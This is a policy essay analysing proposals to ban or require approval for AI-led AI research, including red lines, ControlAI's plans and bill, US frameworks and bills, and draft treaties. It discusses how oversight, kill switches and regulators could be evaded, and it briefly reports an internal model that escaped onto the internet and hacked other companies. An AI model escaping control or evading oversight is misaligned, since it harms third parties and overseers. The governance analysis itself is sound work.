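For the fourth premise, Segerie compared AI with aviation and nuclear power. He argued that safety limits in those fields are somewhat arbitrary, since a permitted yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 could as easily have been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but that having a limit is what matters. He would let a technical body define the AI limits and revise them as the science changes. The comparison is a good one, but it favors naming the approver. An arbitrary limit is useful in aviation because a public authority can refuse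 to let an aircraft fly. Segerie also named a decision-maker himself when he floated a stricter red line against deploying AI systems with a non-trivial chance of killing everyone, with that chance determined by "a panel of experts chosen by an international institution".

The case against leaving the approver open also has four premises:

1. If a rule requires human authorization and doesn't say whose, whoever controls the system can give it.
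2. The developer controls the system.
3. The developer usually gains by saying yes.
4. When AI does most of the research, the human who signs may only be confirming what an AI has already decided.

If all four hold, automated AI research would continue at nearly the same pace even if every country adopted the ban. The FAQ's wording makes the first two hard to dispute, and the commercial pressure behind the third is clear.

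The fourth is the rubber-stamp objection, which a commenter raised when the organizers announced the Call. Since a ban on every use of AI in research would stop ordinary work, the red line would presumably have to target fully autonomous self-improvement. A laboratory could then comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might hardly slow it down. Suppose the system proposes 200 changes a day. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has less than two and a half minutes for each. She could reject every change she doesn't understand, but her laboratory would then fall behind one whose reviewer approves such changes.

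The commenter considered two remedies. One is to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is and allow only a moderate degree of autonomy. The other is to ignore research methods and limit AI systems' abilities, for instance how well AI agents can run a small business or manage a software project. A limit on ability has the advantage of not depending on anyone's consent, but somebody would still have to run the tests, and the limit would also apply to capable systems that no one uses for AI research.

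Segerie's replies only partly answer the objection. Asked why superintelligence was not among the red lines, he said that states also need a line for the systems that come before it, which is why the list covers self-improvement. That is a reason to want the ban, but not evidence that a human signature would slow anything. He also argued that an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, able to inspect companies, would help tremendously. Such inspectors could find out that the reviewer spent two minutes on each change, but they would need a standard for genuine authorization to call this a violation, and the FAQ describes the authorization only as "explicit".

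Another critic thought the examples were so vague that almost any complaint about AI could count as a red line. He made up a few of his own, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, and predicted conflict once signatories discovered they had agreed to very different things. Segerie conceded that the negotiations could be painful, but replied that states should work together to create a threshold where no natural one exists.

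### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

The organizers had proposed that states endorse first red lines at the AI summit in India in February and refine them at a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. This plan falls well short of the signed appeal, which calls for the agreement itself by that date. The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months. Participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control.

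On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway responded by launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published with the names of 22 political leaders. The call states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but again does not specify which humans. It asks members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting would take place after a system had crossed a threshold, so it could not replace prior approval. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the call is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

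Britain and France did join seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in signing the Paris Declaration on November 9. In the text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, over a model's whole life. Developers also promise to keep the means of shutting their models down, "including during training and internal use". These commitments reach into the laboratory, where self-improvement would happen. A national authority could make its own consent one of the standards, and the companies would have promised to comply. But the declaration does not ask any authority to do so, and it contains no red lines. It is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of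 Ottawa, supported its contents but said that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

Segerie reported that the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the Security Council in September 2025. A year later, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly about self-regulation. Self-regulation tends to leave decisions about self-improvement with the companies.

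The record on autonomous weapons gives another reason to doubt that diplomats will soon fill in the details. States have been discussing human control over lethal weapons, one of the FAQ's ten examples, for more than a decade. Talks in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

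On November 24, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The Call's deadline was five weeks away, but the work he requested could take until late 2027, and a framework for managing risk need not include any prohibitions.

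Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, had warned in September that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that he wanted the European Union and the American government to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The hacking laws he mentioned can punish a company after its AI system has broken into someone's computers, but they do not require the company to get anyone's approval before the system improves itself.

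## A Narrow Path: a ban enforced by a national regulator

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The Beijing scientists would have allowed self-improvement with human approval, but ControlAI's condition does not mention approval. The other conditions rule out AI systems that can break out of their environment, systems that nobody can show to be safe, and systems with superhuman general intelligence.

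The plan has three phases. Phase 0 consists of national laws and institutions, which should be strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states does not undo the national measures. In Phase 2, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The ban on AIs improving AIs belongs to Phase 0, so national regulators would enforce it from the start. They would be independent of day-to-day politics and could stop training runs, permanently revoke licenses and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

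### Found systems and major roles

A literal ban on AIs improving AIs would cover a spelling correction in a line of training code. ControlAI narrowed it in two ways.

The ban applies only to *found systems*, which are AIs produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a human. It does not cover a tax calculator, because a programmer chooses every rule in it. It does cover a language model, because engineers write only the training procedure, and gradient descent then finds the weights that make the model work.

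The ban also depends on how much the AI contributes. An AI may not have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It may write trivial functions, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, may correct typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimizing its own parameters. The ban is meant to keep the feedback loop of AIs improving AIs slow enough for people to understand and supervise, and to stop a determined group from using AI to break through safety limits.

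These examples are very far apart, and most of the work at an AI company lies between them. A critic of the plan gave the example of a function that searches for good training settings, such as the size of each gradient descent step. An assistant can write it in a few lines, and the critic would call it trivial. But good settings can noticeably improve a model, so the function might count as major if it is judged by its effect rather than by the effort of writing it.

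In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, the critic argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. Many programmers let an AI assistant draft a function and then edit it. If that counts as a major role for the AI, laboratories would lose a tool they use all day and would strongly oppose the rule. If it does not count because an engineer made the edits, an AI could draft nearly everything.

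The critic also doubted that the condition adds much to the other three. It mainly guards against an accidental runaway in AI abilities and against malicious groups who use AI to build dangerous systems faster. The likelihood of a runaway is disputed, and other measures might stop malicious groups more effectively. The critic preferred a less burdensome plan that would keep the other three conditions and rely more on responding to evidence of danger.

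ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems had greatly reduced the burden, because the rule would apply to only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most innocuous software alone. The counterargument was that the rule would still be onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights that gradient descent found.

The rejoinder is right about AI laboratories, where almost every model is a found system. The definition does protect some tools, such as a program for searching training settings that an engineer wrote herself. If a language model writes the same program, the regulator has to decide whether the model played a major role. The definition of found systems does not answer that question, which was the critic's original one.

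### Whether anyone can grant an exception

ControlAI's own summary of the plan gives nobody the power to waive the condition. The national regulator enforces it, and the summary describes no procedure for a developer to request permission.

The international institutions of Phase 1 don't fill this gap, since their task is to keep the controls from collapsing and to build a lasting system of oversight. The plan also proposes GUARD, an international AI project, and one commenter compared the core idea to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. If states wanted to allow self-improvement in one place, GUARD would be an obvious candidate, but the summary does not exempt it from the ban. The summary also doesn't specify whether the scientific progress of Phase 2 would end the ban, or who would decide that it had.

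A Narrow Path allows minor help and forbids major help, whether or not anyone consents. In practice, whoever decides that a contribution is minor has the power to permit it.

### Three licenses

ControlAI later condensed its national proposals into short briefs for policymakers. The general brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which study advanced AI, into regulators that issue three kinds of license.

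A *training license* covers any run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. A *compute license* covers cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. An *application license* covers developers who build on a licensed model. It is meant to keep modified models within the safety rules, particularly when their capabilities grow. Approval is automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades".

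A data center exactly at the second compute threshold would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. The compute license therefore covers data centers far too small to train the largest models in a practical time. This is useful for a ban on self-improvement, because much AI research consists of small experiments. But while the license holder has to know its customers and its chips, it doesn't have to find out whether a person or an AI designed an experiment.

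A developer could satisfy all three requirements while an AI did most of its research, and only the ban on AIs improving AIs could then stop it. Suppose the developer already has a licensed model, and an AI agent designs a further round of training that takes 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of the training threshold. The brief leaves open whether the regulator would count this round separately from the original run. If it does, the round needs no training license. The data center already has its compute license. The developer then reports no significant gain in capability and automatically receives its application license.

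An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would define the main thresholds and the capabilities that require a license. It could therefore decide what counts as a "significant" upgrade, which the Global Call leaves open. But raising a threshold would not lift the prohibitions, because they also apply to models below the thresholds. The Board could also order the shutdown of a model or an application, but it has no stated power to let an AI improve another AI.

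### Two bans in one brief

The general brief words the prohibition on self-improvement in two ways. The regulator's mandate includes prohibiting "unauthorised replication, environmental breakout, and autonomous self-improvement". The detailed list of prohibitions forbids any AI to "improve or develop other AI systems", "particularly those not directly written by humans".

The first version applies only when the system acts autonomously, so a developer could comply by keeping a person in charge. The second applies whether or not a person directs the system. One version concerns a system changing itself, while the other concerns changes to other systems.

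| What the AI does | Ban on "autonomous self-improvement" | "No AIs Improving AIs" |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains itself with nobody directing it | Forbidden | Unclear, because it is not another system |
| Retrains itself under an engineer's direction | Allowed | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Builds a successor with nobody directing it | Unclear, because it does not change itself | Forbidden |
| Develops a successor under an engineer's direction | Allowed | Forbidden |

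The last row matters most to a developer because it describes how automated AI research would probably begin. A company could cite the mandate to continue such a project, and a regulator could cite the list to shut it down. The regulator has the better case because the list is more specific. The word "particularly" also makes the ban's scope less clear. The 2024 plan used the found-system definition to limit the ban, but the brief treats systems that humans did not write as only the main concern, so its ban could also cover hand-written AI.

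Neither version provides a way to get approval, although other rules in the same ControlAI brief mention authorization. The brief forbids "unauthorised" replication, and it bars an AI system from reaching external networks "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the degree or scope unsafe. The rule on networks assumes that somebody, probably the operator, grants access and that the regulator can overrule the decision. ControlAI could have written the same arrangement into the ban on AIs improving AIs. Its absence suggests that the ban was meant to be absolute, though in so short a brief it may be an oversight.

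### The British and American versions

ControlAI's British and American versions have the same three licenses and the same mismatch, but place the regulator differently. In the British version, the AI Security Institute becomes an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American version proposes an agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by commissioners whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration.

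The American version allows automatic approval in fewer cases. An application must both be substantially similar to an existing license and involve no significant upgrade, and the developer must declare what the model is for. An agent that does AI research would have trouble qualifying if the existing license covered a customer service chatbot.

The American version also includes a reason for the ban on AIs improving AIs, which is to prevent "runaway AI development out of human control". A developer might argue that research under close human direction is not runaway development and so falls outside the ban. This is about the closest the briefs come to an exception, and it would depend on how a regulator or court used the stated purpose.

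Only the general brief specifies what happens to a developer that breaks a prohibition. The regulator could take away its licenses, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The national versions include the Board's shutdown power but not these sanctions.

The American version contains a slip that, read literally, allows developers to build an AI only if a robust safety case "cannot be made". ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, submitted to the White House science office on March 14, 2025, corrects this to "can be made". ControlAI also wrote there that it feared automated AI research because it expected companies to hand much of their research to AI systems as soon as those systems were good enough, after which "no country or company will be in control of what happens next". If that prediction is right, a manager's approval would not help much.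 But the submission, like the briefs, contains both versions of the ban and no approval procedure.

### A bill with an approval clause

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill by ControlAI on September 8, 2026. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, creates criminal offenses and gives the Home Secretary powers to investigate and stop the work, but it does not provide for licenses.

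The draft classes automated AI research as an "accelerant", an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Anyone who intentionally engages in it commits an offense. The list of research activities is long and covers choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data and designing chips. But the offense requires AI systems that act with "material autonomy", which has two parts:

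1. The AI determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No natural person has specified or approved these before each material stage of direction or design.

Both parts must hold, so if a person approves the plan before each stage, the AI does not act with material autonomy and the work isn't automated AI research under the draft. ControlAI's plan and briefs had no approval clause, but its bill has one. Like the Beijing statement, the bill doesn't specify which human must approve. The approver must be a "natural person", but need not hold an office or be independent of the developer.

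The draft is much clearer than the Beijing statement about when approval must come. A signature in January could not cover every project until December unless the whole year counted as one stage. But the draft does not define a material stage. If an agent proposes a new training method, writes the code, tests the method on small models and then trains a large one, a cautious lawyer might count four stages. The laboratory might count only two, the choice of method and the final run, in which case its head of research could comply by reading two summaries and signing twice.

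ControlAI guarded against token human involvement only in the draft's section on dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulation. That section treats an AI as acting independently even if a person is involved, when that involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". For automated research, the draft does not require the approver to understand the plan, spend any minimum time on it or keep a record. Because the lack of approval is part of the definition, prosecutors would presumably have to prove that nobody had approved.

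The penalties could be as high as life in prison for an individual and, for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. They would give managers a strong reason not to forget the signature, but signing takes very little effort.

Approval does not protect a developer from every charge. The draft separately forbids reckless work that risks producing superintelligence, which it defines by an AI's ability to neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. If approved research had materially improved a model's hacking skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, but it would still have to decide whether the developer had acted unreasonably. The draft gives a court some control over dangerous results but leaves approval of the research to the developer.

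The Home Secretary's powers are mostly to inspect laboratories and suspend their activities. Inspectors could enter a laboratory on reasonable suspicion of automated research, read its records and test its systems. The Home Secretary could issue a notice suspending an activity for a set period if they reasonably believed both that a breach had occurred or was likely and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. None of these powers lets the Home Secretary authorize research in advance.

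The bill is unlikely to pass. Private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government will not support this one but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

ControlAI has also drafted a ban for the United States. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who proposed an international treaty in 2023, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the organization had shared the draft with congressional offices of both parties. He described it as a ban on superintelligence that lets other AI development continue. That description leaves open how the draft treats automated research.

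### Testing the plan against a determined developer

In 2025, Apart Research organized a sprint to find weaknesses in ControlAI's policies. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed all six of the plan's policies. He found vague definitions, which he tried to correct, and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. He also thought states would need more incentives to sign up.

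Another participant asked how the plan would work in China and concluded that its independent regulator was unrealistic there. Officials and favored companies could pressure the regulator, which might begin with small concessions, such as accepting an underreported training run. Calling an AI's contribution minor would be an even easier concession, because no instrument measures that contribution.

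Local governments could make matters worse if they saw a laboratory as a source of growth and prestige. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions and disabling air monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. The critic expected local officials to protect an AI laboratory in a similar way, by helping it shape its safety assessments and manage inspections.

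The developer could also mislead the regulator directly. In one of the critic's scenarios, a laboratory trains several models, each below the compute threshold, and its internal review boards certify that everything complies. The laboratory then merges the models into a much more capable system. A regulator that relies on the company's paperwork would not notice the increase in capability. If an AI had planned the merger, the same paperwork could describe the AI's role as minor.

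The critic proposed relying less on the regulator's independence and more on its competence and outside verification. China's civil nuclear regulators work within Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear facilities there. Outside verification could help catch false reports, but it would not stop the national government from leaving the agreement. The critic thought withdrawal would become more likely as China became able to make its own advanced chips, but suggested that the United States and the leading laboratories might currently be a bigger obstacle than China. The fees in ControlAI's American brief create a milder pressure of the same kind, because the agency would depend on money from the companies whose work it classified.

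### Who classifies a borderline contribution first

Under A Narrow Path, ControlAI's briefs and the British bill, the developer decides whether an AI's help was trivial. When an assistant drafts a function and an engineer edits it, the engineer makes that decision, or more likely never considers the question. None of ControlAI's texts requires her to report the help. The regulator might learn of it from a license application, but the developer writes the application and so chooses how to describe the AI's part. Under the British bill, the developer also decides how many material stages a project has and when a person needs to approve.

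The regulator judges after the developer does, but can override the developer's judgment. The Board in the briefs could shut a model down, and the Home Secretary could suspend a project, but either would first have to hear about it. The government may be most likely to learn of a disputed classification through whistleblowers or self-reporting, and the British draft would protect whistleblowers and reduce the fear of self-reporting.

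A commenter on *A Narrow Path* noticed a similar problem with its emergency kill switch. A company may be slow to shut down a model if doing so loses it money, so the commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. ControlAI could likewise require developers to submit cases they are unsure how to classify and wait for the regulator's ruling. But with assistants drafting code all day, the regulator would need either a very large staff or a definition of "major" clear enough that few cases were doubtful.

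## Government power over automated AI research in proposals for national law

The regulator ControlAI proposes could license training runs and shut models down. Most other American proposals from 2026 would give the government less power. Suppose a laboratory wants its model to choose and run next month's experiments by itself. If the law requires approval, the laboratory must wait until an official consents. If the government can only block the work, the laboratory can begin and continue unless an official finds grounds to stop it. If the law requires only reporting, the laboratory can begin and continue as long as it makes the required reports.

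The difference between an approval rule and a power to block matters most when the official is overworked. Under an approval rule, the research must wait until the official reads the application, whereas under a power to block it can continue while the report goes unread. A power to block can work almost as well as an approval rule if the official hears of the project early, but it is of little use once the model has finished.

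### Why the word "deploy" matters

Rules on deployment may apply to a developer that uses a model only for its own research, though the developer could argue that it has not deployed anything. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly include internal use.

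Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Under that definition, a laboratory deploys a model when it starts using the model for its own research. A deployment rule that seems to be about products would then cover much of automated AI research.

The texts allow this reading, but courts have not settled the question, and a developer facing a penalty would argue for the narrower reading. Even the wider one may not cover a model that changes its own weights during training, before anyone in the company has started using it, because the company has arguably not made it available to anybody.

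Stix and colleagues addressed their own recommendations to companies. An oversight board inside each company would supervise internal deployment. Selected government agencies would receive information about the systems, but the developer would remain the approving authority.

### Four proposals from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, relies on duties to report, while Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a power to block. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about slowing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, then worked out what "pacing" might involve. Two of the proposals give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),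 the Commerce Department's office for testing AI.

| Proposal | Kind of power | Who sets the threshold | Who decides that a developer has crossed it | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Power to block | The legislature, with yearly review by an agency | The developer or an outside evaluator finds the risk; an agency or court acts on it | Reports cover riskier internal models; orders concern "deployment" |
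| OpenAI's blueprint | Duty to report | Policymakers, using CAISI's measures | Unspecified for self-improvement | Periodic assessments do; the pre-release test does not |
| IFP's account of pacing | Duty to report for now | CAISI, in guidelines | Unspecified | Yes, the thresholds concern research itself |
| Employees' letter | None yet; closest to a power to block | Unspecified | Unspecified | Automated research is its subject |

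None of the four would make a developer obtain approval before starting automated research.

### What would trigger a block

Anthropic's rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Automated research is on the list because it could amplify the other three.

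The agency could act only on a listed violation. A developer commits one if it fails to publish a required report, or if its outside evaluator is unqualified, has a conflict of interest or gets too little time and access. It also commits one if its own risk assessment or the evaluator finds that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's proposed safeguards against overreach include barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and requiring it to go to court for any remedy. A finding of significant risk would therefore have to come from the developer or an evaluator it has engaged, although the government might assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

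The remedies are fines, bans on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Elsewhere the framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so a regulator could argue that a ban on deployment also stops a laboratory from using a new model to do research. The laboratory could reply that the ban does not cover internal use, because the drafters wrote "internally" where they meant to include it. Either way, the order might come late, because risk reports are due only every six months and an AI could do a great deal of research in between.

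Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays an October report by Politico, describes a narrower bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. The government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research is not one of the listed dangers, so it could justify a block only if it led to one of them. The Commerce Department would bring the case, and federal judges in Washington would decide it.

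### Tests without a veto

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The test would not apply to a model that the company never releases. OpenAI proposes separate, periodic assessments of such models by outside organizations that CAISI certifies. These organizations would first examine internal deployments and progress toward recursive self-improvement, among other things, and developers would share their own measurements with CAISI. This would give the government information about automated research but no power to stop it.

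OpenAI went somewhat further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called on governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He did not say who would decide whether it is safe. A government that enforced the safety bars could block development, but Lehane still referred Congress to the June blueprint, which gives CAISI no such power.

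A safety bar also requires a way to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed measure. A duty to monitor RSI therefore binds nobody until someone develops one. OpenAI would have CAISI do so with the AI companies, using figures the companies supply. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous."

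If the chosen measure is the share of code that AI writes, a laboratory where people choose every experiment could score higher than one where AI chooses most of them. A company that helped pick the measure would have a reason to prefer one that made it look safe.

Khan accepts that CAISI needs help from industry, which has most of the expertise. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their wording. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government staff might assess them directly instead of waiting for a new industry of private assessors. She also suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension, so that developers do not automatically get permission when the evaluator is overworked.

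Neither CAISI nor a licensing agency would have a measure of how much of a developer's research runs without people. The agency could refuse a license to any developer that failed to show this, while CAISI could only ask for a better report.

As partial measures, IFP suggests that a company could disclose how often people review an AI's work on each type of task, or how the company divides computing power between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. But IFP recommends against making these disclosures compulsory. The legal duties it supports concern risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

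### What "pacing" would require

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask it to slow any company yet, though the tools would be useful only if someone could eventually use them to do so. IFP notes that the request is broad enough to cover many policies.

Under IFP's version, CAISI would consult AI companies and outside experts, then write guidelines with risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight for automated research. After a breach, the government would *consider* incentives for moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research, defenses against misuse or useful products. IFP leaves the coordination to elected political leaders but does not specify who would declare a breach.

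These thresholds apply to research activities, so a laboratory could not avoid them by keeping its model in-house. It could, however, decline the incentives and continue its research. IFP does not think automated research justifies even this approach yet, and it wants to avoid a regulatory apparatus that somebody might misuse.

### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues, whose interviewees split over red lines in 2025, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Of those interviewed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

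Several participants saw problems with timing, as well as with definition and verification. One former company researcher feared that a red line set too early would hold back useful work and that one set too late would be useless. A current company researcher thought that AI might reach a fixed threshold with little effect, making the threshold look silly in hindsight. Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is at least easy to see.

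These objections count more against fixed thresholds than against approval requirements. The study defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, which is different from a rule that requires permission. An official who judges each request can consider new evidence, though this also gives the official a lot of discretion.

Only five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, so the study is weak evidence that researchers want reporting instead of red lines. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through professional contacts or referrals. The interviews took place almost a year before the employees' letter, so opinion inside the companies may have changed since.

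### The law in December 2026

No law in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union or China appears to require a government's approval before an AI leads AI research.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover the models they use internally. It requires no disclosures specific to automated research, according to IFP, though it could protect an employee who reports that such research is creating a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty but takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. IFP concluded that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked other companies. OpenAI describes Illinois's SB 315 as sharing the core requirements of the other two.

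The European Union's AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Providers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they need no license to train. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt companies that only develop the technology. Its 2023 rules on research ethics do require a committee to approve some sensitive projects in advance, but that committee normally belongs to the institution doing the research, and the rules do not single out AI that does AI research.

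The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Bills before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to an approval rule among the bills in Congress. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. This would prohibit retraining a large model, whether engineers or the model itself did it.

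Accounts of what follows the pause differ. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorization to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only approval before deployment. Requiring authorization for development would give the department control over large training runs, whether people or an AI designed them. If only deployment needs approval, a laboratory might let an AI do its research as long as it did not release the resulting models. Neither account describes a permit specifically for automated research, so an AI could presumably design and train a model below the threshold without one.

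Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. This description comes from Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, which relays CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared in September, before introducing the bill. The agency would also license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report to it. These powers would clearly cover internal research, but it is unclear from this account whether one approval could cover future projects or each would need its own.

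The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would also have to build the technical means to carry out these orders.

Several other bills would improve the government's information:

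- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much work AI completes without human review, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.
- The FRONTIER Act contains wider regulation too, but its rules on internal models, as IFP describes them, require confidential risk summaries and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

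The word "unprompted" could considerably weaken the last of these. A laboratory that had told its model to automate research could argue that the model was only following instructions, so the laboratory had nothing to report.

Cappelletti considers the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November it was still in committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, has urged Democrats to make a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence their top priorities from the first day.

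## Draft treaties: approval by an international authority

Only an agreement between states could keep a developer from moving automated AI research to the country with the weakest rules. In September 2025, MIRI put a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November, MIRI researchers published a revised version, which they called an agreement. Both versions would create an authority that could refuse permission to train an AI. Neither A Narrow Path's international institutions nor the verification body in the Global Call's FAQ would have that power.

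### From fifteen states to two

The September treaty would establish an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, every member state would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties. The conference would set overall policy and elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, without a veto. If the council could not reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, it would vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could decide a matter as important as a new compute threshold. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work.

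In November, Scher and colleagues replaced the ISIA with a looser coalition. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which takes over most of the Secretariat's work. Other states can join the coalition, and the council may invite some to its discussions, but they have no vote unless the council admits them as council members.

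The researchers argue that this reflects who already holds power over AI, and that a small council can respond faster. The main difficulty with the ISIA, already described in the notes to the September draft, is that states might not trust a central agency with so much authority, or might suspect its strongest members of controlling it. In the November version, the two countries do much of the checking themselves, through their own intelligence services.

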